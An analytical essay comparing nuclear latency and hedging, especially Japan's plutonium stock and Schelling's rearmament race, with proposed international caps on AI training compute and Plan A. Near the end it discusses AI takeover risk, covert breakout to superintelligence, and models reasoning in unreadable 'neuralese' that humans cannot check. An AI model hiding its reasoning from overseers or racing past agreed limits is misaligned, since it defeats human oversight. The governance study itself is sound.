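# AI compute caps and breakout: what nuclear latency research says about many states at the threshold

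## Nuclear latency and AI compute caps: the two things compared

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology and material base to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. Japan, the usual example, can enrich uranium and owns more than forty tons of separated plutonium. A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements based on such a cap because they fear that large enough training runs will produce systems that nobody can control.

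A state whose laboratories train AI models up to the compute cap has the chips, engineers and methods to exceed it, much as Japan has the plutonium and physicists to build a nuclear weapon. If the agreement failed, little except the state's own choice would hold it back. A cap also stops the leading states while others are still advancing towards it, so the number of states at the threshold could grow for as long as the agreement lasted. How worrying this is depends on chips and algorithms, and also on how states behave when they are close to having a forbidden weapon, about which nuclear history offers some evidence.

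### Latency, hedging and breakout

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with a few percent uranium-235 and bombs need a far higher share, but the same machines can produce both. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Reprocessing plants separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, and reactor operators can then mix it with uranium and burn it as mixed oxide (MOX) fuel.

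Enrichment and reprocessing have ordinary civilian uses, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) permits them under inspection. According to a Brookings chapter (2016), any country with enrichment or reprocessing in its nuclear program "unavoidably attains some degree of latency". *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have had a latent capacity at some point and 10 that have obtained weapons.

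Latency is a matter of equipment and skill, while hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping open, or shortening, the path to a weapon without taking it. The concept comes from Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002), in which he tried to explain why forecasts in the 1960s of dozens of nuclear-armed states turned out wrong. Many governments had started towards the bomb and turned back, or had held off from the start, and Levite gave most of the credit to the political climate that the United States created. But some of them neither pursued a weapon nor dismantled the means to make one, and he called this hedging.

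Outsiders can count a state's centrifuges but have to infer its policy, so whether a state is hedging is disputed in most cases. This is one reason later scholars tried to sort hedgers by circumstances that anyone can observe. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) listed hedging alongside three strategies of active pursuit, and Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divided hedgers further. Narang assigns a state to a type by asking a short series of questions, as Shaw explains in a review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

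In Narang's typology, a state that collects the technology without facing an acute security threat is a technical hedger. Narang words its stance as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to protect is an insurance hedger. It will go nuclear if a stated condition is met, typically the loss of its protector, and it works beforehand to shorten the time it would need. A threatened state with no such protector is a hard hedger as long as its domestic politics remain divided over the bomb. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Narang's examples: Argentina and Brazil for technical hedging, Japan and Germany for insurance hedging, and Sweden and Switzerland for hard hedging.

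A state moves from hedging to pursuing the bomb once a domestic consensus for it forms. States too strong for others to stop can sprint openly, and a few find a great power willing to tolerate their programs. Narang expects most future proliferators to have neither advantage, and so to build in secret.

A threshold state is one that could cross a prohibited or dangerous line soon after deciding to. In the AI case, such a state trains models at the cap and has the means to exceed it. Breakout is crossing the line after deciding to abandon restraint, and covert breakout is doing so in secret. Breakout time is the time from that decision until the dangerous capability exists.

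Breakout time can't be looked up for every country. Scott Sagan, whom Shaw quotes, reviewed the coding schemes and the complexities of the nuclear fuel cycle in 2010 and concluded that any general measure of latency "is likely to be a chimera". Estimates are more meaningful when they concern one country, one route to the bomb and one set of known plants, as they did for the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. AI has the added difficulty that the agreed cap may be far from the amount of compute that would be dangerous. A state that exceeds a training cap by one percent has broken the agreement but has probably not gained a capability that would alarm anyone.

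### Japan, the model case

Japan has a wider range of fuel-cycle technology than any other state without nuclear weapons. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) describes the country's unwavering commitment, despite opposition at home and abroad, to enrichment, reprocessing, a stock of separated plutonium, and work on a fast breeder reactor, a type that the United States and others abandoned as too costly and dangerous. The 2011 Fukushima meltdowns badly hurt the industry, but the government kept the fuel cycle.

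Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the latest official account, the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan, 21.7 in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France. Japanese utilities had paid for reprocessing in both foreign countries. Japan's reprocessing plants recovered no plutonium in 2024 or 2025, and its reactors consumed none in 2025. The domestic stock still rose from 8.6 to about 9.9 tons, because a French plant made about 1.3 tons into MOX fuel and shipped it to the Takahama power station.

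The Japanese news agency Kyodo estimated that Japan's 44.4 tons of plutonium would be enough for several thousand warheads, a figure repeated by EurAsian Times (2026). Only the plutonium held in Japan, a little over a fifth of the total, matters for a fast breakout. By Kyodo's ratio, that would still be enough for hundreds of warheads. However, the Cabinet Office lists most of it as MOX powder and fuel assemblies, from which a weapons program would first have to extract the plutonium. About two thirds of this plutonium consists of fissile isotopes, a lower share than weapon designers prefer.

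The stock is officially meant for fuel. Japan has a declared principle of holding no plutonium without a specific use, and in 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the total, but progress is slow. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects Takahama to use about 0.7 tons in fiscal year 2026. At that rate, the present stock would last at least sixty years, even if Japan separated no more plutonium.

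Japan, the model case of nuclear latency, is in good standing with inspectors, and its latency is legal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT, concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Japan also signed the agency's Additional Protocol, which allows stricter inspections, in 1998.

Japan's policy against nuclear weapons developed alongside its alliance with the United States. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The next year Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to pledge nuclear weapons against China if war broke out, and McNamara and President Johnson gave the assurance. Sato had at first supported a Japanese bomb. In 1967, after Washington had pressed him on nonproliferation and his own government's studies had favored relying on American protection,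 he announced three principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them in. A year later he combined these with reliance on the American deterrent in a single policy statement. According to Samuels and Schoff, he privately called the principles "nonsense". Japan signed the NPT in 1970, Sato won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, and Japan ratified the treaty in 1976.

Samuels and Schoff think Japan hedges on purpose, and the record they assemble is hard to explain any other way. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had government lawyers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense, and later governments repeated that position. An original member of the Atomic Energy Commission recalled repeated pressure to do basic research on a bomb. In 1969 a Foreign Ministry policy study stated that Japan would keep the economic and technical potential to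 produce nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the NPT. Satoshi Morimoto, who became defense minister decades later, described the civilian nuclear program as a "latent deterrent". Narang, in Shaw's summary, adds that whenever the region's security has been shaken, Japanese leaders have publicly mentioned the nuclear option and Washington has responded by reaffirming its protection.

Llewelyn Hughes, whom Samuels and Schoff cite as a dissenter, objects to describing Japan as hedging because the word implies a coherent national strategy, and he sees none behind the country's nuclear energy program. He does agree that the legal barriers to a bomb can be overcome. Some also suspect that Sato never seriously wanted nuclear weapons and talked about them to extract guarantees from Washington, which would still be a deliberate use of latency.

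The evidence shows fairly clearly that senior officials wanted to keep the option open, but not that they built the fuel cycle for that purpose. Why they built it doesn't affect estimates of breakout time, because the plutonium is there either way, but it matters a good deal for guessing whether Japan would ever use the option. An insurance hedger's restraint depends on how reliable its ally's protection is, and Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, see the United States on the verge of a new debate over the alliances that provide that protection.

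### What a limit on training compute limits

To train an AI model, a computer adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each text fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-four zeros.

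Chip speed is measured in a similarly named unit, FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 processor is the usual standard of comparison, so a stock of mixed chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If half of that capacity goes to useful work, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, and 1,000 can do so in about three weeks.

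A per-run cap limits the size of a single training run. On its own, it doesn't limit the number of runs or the number of chips. After one run, the operator may train a second model of the same size, then a third, or rent the chips out to people who want to run finished models. A state can also keep buying processors for years without breaking the cap.

A compute cap also doesn't hold capability constant. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation, and this algorithmic progress means that models trained at a fixed cap improve from year to year. The proposals address this by lowering the cap as methods improve and by restricting the research. Lowering the cap prohibits training that developers had lawfully done the year before. Restricting research requires policing what people think and tell each other, which inspectors can't count as they count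 processors.

### Three proposals

The oldest of the three, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Its draft articles borrow from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit all AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. The ban covers training, possession and use, by armed forces as well as companies. The parties would report their large concentrations of advanced chips, rehearse how to halt a dangerous training run, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The draft has few details on verification and leaves the inspecting agency to later negotiation.

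In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a much fuller design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave training below 10^22 unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the coalition and bring in or suppress everyone else.

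The MIRI agreement controls chips because outsiders can't observe computation directly. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new production, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size needs about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24, so a cheater who stayed under the chip limit would progress slowly with today's methods. To keep those methods from improving too much, the agreement restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

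The cap is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative number because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Miotti had proposed the same number two years earlier. Because methods improved in between, it would have allowed more capable models in 2025 than in 2023.

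Plan A is a year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, describes the mechanism at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and assume that the other side cheats with the rest.

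Under Plan A, all new training halts temporarily, then development resumes under a ceiling on AI capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make smarter ones safe. Plan A is only partly a compute cap, because the ceiling limits what the models can do and the countries use audited data centers to enforce it.

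Other countries would join as observers with little real vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centers on their own territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. One principle listed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* is to let companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms.

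No international cap on training compute is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and Plan A has to assume an unusually wise American president for its deal to begin.

### The claim in steps

The worry about threshold states can be set out as an argument whose parts one can check separately.

1. A cap stops the leading states and lets late entrants train up to the same level.
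2. By training at that level, a late entrant acquires chips, skilled staff and practical knowledge of how to run large training jobs.
3. The agreement may collapse, and then each state at the cap could exceed it quickly.
4. Letting states catch up therefore multiplies the threshold states, and leaves the world with more possible breakouts than it had when the cap began.

Step 1, catching up, could be fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without binding anyone else, the next actor would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the frontier, and a cap at 10^24 FLOP lies well below it. A thousand H100s could complete a training run at Scher and colleagues' cap in three weeks, and at the price they give, those chips would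 cost about $31 million, which many governments can afford.

But a country with a thousand chips can train at the cap and not far beyond it, so it is not yet a threshold state. Step 2 therefore depends heavily on how many chips an agreement lets late entrants accumulate and on who controls the buildings that house them. MIRI's agreement is strict on both points. It keeps every sizeable cluster under monitoring and bans much of the research a newcomer would learn from. Plan A, by design, spreads capability, publishes the methods and puts data centers on other countries' soil. It also keeps adding chips while it holds algorithms back, which risks an overhang, meaning resources that accumulate unused under a restriction and would speed progress if the restriction ended. Alexander says that including other countries isn't strictly necessary, since none of them can do much with AI at present.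 After ten years of Plan A, some of them presumably could.

The planners don't dispute the first half of step 3. Astral Codex Ten ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. Whether the second half would happen "quickly" depends on how many chips each state has, who holds them on the day the agreement ends, and how far above the cap the dangerous capability lies.

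Step 4 also implies a comparison with a world that has no cap. Late entrants there would still buy chips and train larger models, and the number of states able to reach 10^24 FLOP would still rise, but those states would remain behind the leaders, who would have advanced further. Under a cap, the same states catch up with the leaders, so if the agreement then fails, they all start from about the same place.

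## The view that many threshold states make a dangerous world

When several states are equally close to building a forbidden weapon and the agreement between them is failing, each has to wonder whether another has already started. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on conflict and bargaining, studied this situation in the context of total nuclear disarmament, decades before anyone proposed a compute cap. He argued that if the nuclear powers scrapped every warhead, they would become threshold states and remain dangerous to each other, because they would all still know how to build more.

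### Schelling's rearmament race

Schelling first made the argument in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He reasoned that disarmed governments would still deter one another through their ability to rearm, and that peace would depend on how much a government could gain by starting to rearm first.

Schelling returned to the subject after Henry Kissinger and three other veteran American statesmen called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2007 and President Obama took up the goal in 2009. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that none of the proposals he had read explained why a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

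Schelling thought that whether a country had the bomb was largely a question of time. In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device, he asked whether it now "had" the bomb. He concluded that people who asked this cared about India's experts, laboratories and equipment, and hardly at all about whether it had a finished weapon in storage. Switzerland, he added, didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He therefore thought a useful description of any country's nuclear status would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce, of what yield, and by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, while India, starting again after disarmament, might need a few weeks.

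Schelling didn't think inspectors could do much about this. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator or at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. Only a whistle-blower was likely to expose it. He expected responsible governments to keep some fissile material available, because each would have to assume the others were doing so.

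Schelling worried most about war. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. Governments that already knew how would move faster. Once a major war looked likely, each would expect its rivals to rearm and would rush to do the same. The first government with a few bombs could drop them on its rivals' weapon plants while it built more. It could also threaten to do so unless the rivals let its inspectors in to find the plants, or it could kill their leaders and demand surrender. Each of these acts would pass for self-defense. Schelling wrote that in such a world "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war." He pictured the United States, Russia, Israel, China and up to a dozen others ready to rebuild their weapons at short notice, with lists of foreign facilities to hit.

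The argument depends on whether the state that starts first gains a decisive lead. Suppose two disarmed states would each need T months to produce a usable weapon. One starts secretly, and the other notices after D months and starts at once. The cheater finishes in month T and its rival in month T + D, so the cheater has a monopoly for D months. The pair is unstable if the cheater can use those D months to stop the rival from finishing or to make it submit.

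If a first bomb takes six months to build (T) and the rival starts two months after the cheater (D), the cheater has a monopoly from the sixth month to the eighth. If weapons are harder to build and T is two years, the monopoly still lasts two months. It may give the cheater less of an advantage, though, because a state that needs two years for its first bomb will probably make the next ones slowly too. A cheater making five bombs a month would have about ten more by the time its rival had one, while a cheater making one every two months would have only one more.

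States rarely have the same T. If the cheater needs six months to build a bomb and its rival needs nine, the cheater's lead is three months longer than if their times were equal, and it has a lead even if the rival notices on the first day. The slower state can protect itself by shortening its own path to the bomb, but its neighbor will see it doing so and may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has decided to build one.

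Schelling's historical model for this was the summer of 1914, which he discusses in a passage of *Arms and Influence* (1966) that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces. Continental armies relied on railroads and reservists, which together made mobilization both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. A government preparing to defend itself took the same steps as one preparing to attack.

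Alex Bollfrass, then at the Stimson Center in Washington, disputed that a short monopoly would be decisive. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) repeated the writer Ward Wilson's argument that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but that destroying cities has never won a war. The American Civil War, for example, ended when Union forces surrounded the Confederate armies, well after Atlanta had burned. A handful of bombs would do little against a large army. Bollfrass also thought only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay near a weapon.

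The point about cities doesn't fully address Schelling's scenario, in which the cheater aims its first bombs at the plants and laboratories where its rival is building its own. There may be only a few such sites, and inspectors will have recorded where most of them are. The argument also holds if leaders only fear that a short lead could be decisive. A government that expects its rival to have the world's only bombs next month is unlikely to be much reassured by a historical example like the fall of Atlanta.

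Bollfrass is more persuasive on politics. He argues that the great powers would disarm completely only if relations between them had already become much better and they had agreed on a swift conventional response to cheating. Leaders in such a world would weigh the costs before rearming and would be slower to panic when a rival seemed to be preparing to rearm. This defense doesn't carry over well to AI, because rival governments might agree on a compute cap out of fear, without having come to trust each other.

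The political scientist Harald Müller objects to Schelling's whole method. In his view, Schelling assumes that lessons from the past readily apply to future situations, and contradicts himself when he uses strategic rationality to compare the risks of deterrence and disarmament. It does seem inconsistent to expect leaders to stay calm while thousands of warheads point at them but to panic over a rival's factory. Schelling would presumably answer that the incentives differ. A government with missiles hidden at sea loses little by waiting a week to learn what its rival is doing, while a disarmed government that waits might lose the race to rearm.

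### Why a few weapons might be safer than none

The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that disarmament can be less stable than small arsenals, for a similar reason. Suppose two states each keep 200 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, and one hides ten more. The extra ten change almost nothing, because the other state can still retaliate. But if both have promised to keep none, the state that hides ten has the only warheads in the world, and the other has none to retaliate with.

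Disarmament therefore requires far better verification than arms reduction does. In the mid-1990s Steve Fetter, an expert on verifying disarmament, estimated that even a state's own records would leave its past production of fissile material uncertain by about five percent. For the United States and Russia, that was enough material for about 5,000 weapons. Governments would also have to equalize their ability to rearm by coordinating their civilian nuclear industries and limiting any conventional forces that could destroy the other side's plants.

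Glaser's deeper objection is that disarmament becomes possible only when it is no longer very useful. States that trusted each other enough to live with these uncertainties would already be in little danger from each other's weapons. Disarming might even damage that trust, because a disarmed government would have to treat a minor quarrel as a possible sign of rearmament, while one with a few survivable weapons could let it pass.

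Japan's latency has been tolerable partly because other states have nuclear weapons. If Japan built a bomb, China could still retaliate against it and the United States would still have its own arsenal. If an AI cap worked, nobody would have the forbidden system, so the first state to break out would have a monopoly. In this respect, a capped world is closer to Schelling's disarmed world than to the one in which Japan has been a threshold state. Glaser's remedy doesn't translate easily to AI either. A government can keep 200 warheads under guard for decades, but proponents of compute caps fear that nobody could control even one superintelligent system.

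### War on suspicion

In Schelling's race, a government attacks because it thinks its rival is about to win. Governments may also attack much earlier, to keep a rival from becoming strong. Political scientists call this preventive war, and a state near the nuclear threshold is an obvious target for it.

Preventive war is usually explained by economic growth. A declining power sees a rival overtaking it and fights while it can still win, because the rival can't credibly promise to stay weak. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment instead. A state can choose whether to invest, so a rival can try to deter the investment by threatening war.

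In Debs and Monteiro's model, there is peace if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because the state knows the rival would attack before the weapons were ready and so never starts building them. If the investment may go unnoticed, the state is tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons when it is too late to stop them. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro give the example of the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear weapons program.

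The closer a state is to the threshold, the less time its rivals have to find out whether it has a secret weapons program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects 20 units of harm from a war now and 100 from living with a nuclear-armed rival. If the war would certainly end the rival's program, attacking has the lower expected harm once the government puts the chance of a secret program above one in five. If the rival is ten years from a bomb, the government can put off the decision and collect better evidence. If the rival is two months away, the next piece of evidence may be a nuclear test. Even a state with no secret program has much less time to show its innocence in the second case. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 on the grounds that waiting would make the problem harder to solve.

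The model also supports a well-inspected cap. Debs and Monteiro find that transparency keeps the peace even where the possible shift in power is large, so ten threshold states whose facilities everyone can see might be safer than three that hide theirs. For AI, this argument depends heavily on whether inspectors can find the chips and tell what they are being used for.

### Chains of proliferation

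President John F. Kennedy told a press conference in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have since joined them, bringing the total to nine, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

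The usual argument behind such forecasts is that proliferation spreads in chains. One state's bomb threatens its neighbors, one of them builds its own, and that bomb threatens others. The Soviet Union, for example, hurried to match the United States. India tested a nuclear device ten years after China's first test. Pakistan began to seek the bomb after losing a war to India in 1971, and sped up when India tested. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

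Latency could make a chain of proliferation move faster. If a state needs six months rather than fifteen years to match its neighbor's bomb, that leaves much less time for allies to reassure it, enemies to threaten it or its own government to change. A region full of threshold states could go from no nuclear powers to several within a year, as each government reacts to the last one's decision, without any of them having intended that result.

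Skeptics of the chain argument reply that most of the predicted chains never happened. China's 1964 test alarmed Japan, which asked Washington for a security guarantee. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, but neither South Korea nor Japan has built its own. Egypt never built a bomb to match Israel's. States evidently have other ways to respond to a neighbor's weapon, and the bomb is expensive and brings its own dangers.

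Nicholas Miller, who studies proliferation, argued in 2014 that predictions of a nuclear domino effect were partly self-defeating. In his account, China's test pushed several countries towards the bomb, and fear of further proliferation led the United States to adopt stronger policies against it, which then held those countries back. This fits Levite's view that American influence explains much of the nuclear restraint since the 1960s. It also makes the record less reassuring for AI. The United States could offer Japan protection in place of a bomb, and threaten to withdraw protection from allies that pursued one anyway. If an AI cap collapsed, the United States might be one of the states racing, and it isn't obvious who would restrain the rest.

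More threshold states also mean more risk even if one breakout doesn't lead to others. Suppose each state has a one percent chance of breaking out in a given year, independently of the others. With three such states, the chance of at least one breakout within ten years is about 26 percent. With ten, it is about 63 percent. In reality the risk varies by state, and adding Switzerland to the list hardly matters compared with adding a government that wants to redraw its borders. The assumption of independence would also fail if one breakout made the next more likely.

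### Plan A and dry tinder

In July 2026 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a similar argument against Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software from about 2030 so that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each improvement speeds up the next, doesn't happen too early. Meanwhile, chips build up. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it. The chips could make AI safer to develop, but if the deal broke down they would also make the explosion much faster.

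The growth figures come from Plan A's own supplement, in which the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033 and far more slowly from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that the stock would be about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040, a total of 10,000 times. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so it would make the explosion about 25 times faster (5 × 5). A ten-thousandfold increase is four steps, so it would make it about 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which Davidson rounds to 600.

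The factor of five is a modeling estimate, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the calculation applies it to four successive tenfold increases in compute. Some research steps might also be hard to speed up, however many chips were available. The last column below shows how the result would change if each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year, at five times faster per tenfold rise | The same, at twice as fast per tenfold rise |
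|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | about 2 weeks | about 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | less than a day | about 3 weeks |

Even on the weaker assumption, a collapse in 2040 would leave governments weeks to deal with something that would otherwise have taken a year.

An intelligence explosion would make Schelling's problem worse, because a head start matters more when the technology is moving faster. In the nuclear case, a cheater who escapes notice for three days gains three days. In an intelligence explosion, three days is less than one percent of a takeoff that lasts a year, but about a fifth of one that lasts two weeks. If the takeoff lasts only a day, the cheater finishes before anyone notices. Forethought's critique concludes that one secret project could have superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and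 that a government which feared this would be tempted to go first. This assumes that the government expects to control the system, since otherwise it would have no reason to want it sooner.

Forbidden training methods add to the danger. Plan A requires companies to publish their new training methods, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. This creates a growing public collection of forbidden methods, as if the IAEA published working bomb designs and asked its members not to build them. A state that broke the deal could start using all of the methods almost at once, without having to discover anything.

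The number of possible cheaters would grow as well. Forethought expects more and more companies and countries to acquire the compute and software for a dangerously fast takeoff during the 2030s. Under Plan A, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and all other countries' from 12 to 45 percent. The total stock would be 10,000 times the size. Owning chips would not necessarily let a country break out, because Plan A puts the data centers where rivals can reach them. The plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats, but Davidson doubts that either would do so in time.

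Davidson has a separate worry about China, which is now well behind the United States in both chips and algorithms. Plan A would bring it nearly level in chips and, through publication, fully level in algorithms. If the deal then failed and a race began, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. Even if he is wrong about that, a deal that lets the weaker party catch up changes who is likely to win if it fails. He doesn't consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the danger of AI taking over by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance.

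This criticism applies less to MIRI's proposed agreement, because the agreement restricts the research that would produce a stock of forbidden algorithms. How much it applies to hardware depends on how far the monitored stock of chips may grow while the cap lasts.

Forethought acknowledges that how much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add at most one percentage point, and almost any plan that delayed an explosion would be worth trying. The objection is strongest for people who are more optimistic. Suppose that the risk of extinction was 10 percent, and that a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion. Plan A could then create a danger that would not otherwise have existed, because it involves building so many chips.

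Davidson proposes reversing the plan, so that governments would ban the construction of new data centers and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. Fewer chips would accumulate, so a collapse would be slower and less dangerous, and governments would find it easier to pause again. Newcomers would also find it harder to acquire the hardware for a breakout, which should limit the number of threshold states.

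The alternative has two serious drawbacks. First, developers with few chips would have to get more out of smaller models, probably by letting them reason in internal codes that humans can't read, which researchers call neuralese. With plenty of chips, they can instead run very large models that reason in text people can check. Davidson says developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, but Plan A would let them do it later and with more capable help. Second, a secret project could steal an algorithm more easily than a data center. To reduce this risk, Davidson suggests better security, a preference for algorithms that only work on a very large scale, and software so closely fitted to the official chips that it would run badly on anyone else's.

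Davidson is not sure which approach is safer and suspects that the planners aren't either. He argues for starting with software because governments could change their minds later. If they found that they couldn't trust models with unreadable reasoning, they could start building chips again, although this would take a while. If they had built the chips first and then found that they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to persuade each other to destroy data centers and factories that much of their economies depended on. Davidson still thinks Plan A's basic logic is sound, and he allows that the safety benefits of extra compute may outweigh all his objections to it.

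## The view that latency can be lived with and may even deter

Governments in Schelling's disarmed world are nervous because they all know how to rebuild their weapons. Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, started from the same fact but was more hopeful. He argued that no government would gain much by rebuilding first, because the others would soon have weapons too. Later scholars added that the mere ability to build a bomb can protect a country and win it favors even today, when only some states are armed. If they are right, a world with compute caps and several threshold states might be tolerable, and even safer than a world with only one such state.

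### Weaponless deterrence

In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal committee, which drew up the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy, had a similar idea. It wanted an international authority to own all the dangerous plants, but the authority could never defend them against the army of the country where they stood. As Ford (2010) describes in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, the committee therefore proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would know that its rivals could seize theirs, so it would gain no lasting advantage.

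Schell came to the idea independently, in a 1978 conversation with William Shawn of *The New Yorker*, and worked it out in his book *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier plans for disarmament had seemed to need a world government to punish cheats, and hardly anyone wanted to found one. Schell proposed to rely on deterrence instead: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Humanity can't forget how to make nuclear weapons, so if a state secretly built an arsenal, the countries it threatened would soon build their own, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance. A government that could foresee this would have little reason to cheat.

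Schell's agreement would allow governments to make considerable preparations to rebuild nuclear weapons, and would regulate how ready they could be. He also wanted them to keep defenses against missiles and aircraft. These defenses would be large, tested and openly deployed, and against a cheater's small, untested first force they would give its rivals time to rebuild their own weapons.

Some reviewers missed the mechanism. In The New York Review of Books, Lord Zuckerman reduced the proposal to "agree to agree", and a reader wrote in to complain that he had ignored the argument about deterrence. Others understood the mechanism but disliked it. In a review titled *The Abolition*, like the book, McFarlane (1984) objected that Schell wanted to get rid of the weapons but keep the policy of deterrence.

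The argument depends on how long a cheater would have the only weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheater gains 5 units from each month of monopoly and loses 30 from living among rearmed rivals afterwards. A two-month monopoly would gain it only 10, leaving it worse off than if it hadn't cheated. It would need a monopoly of more than six months to gain more than it loses.

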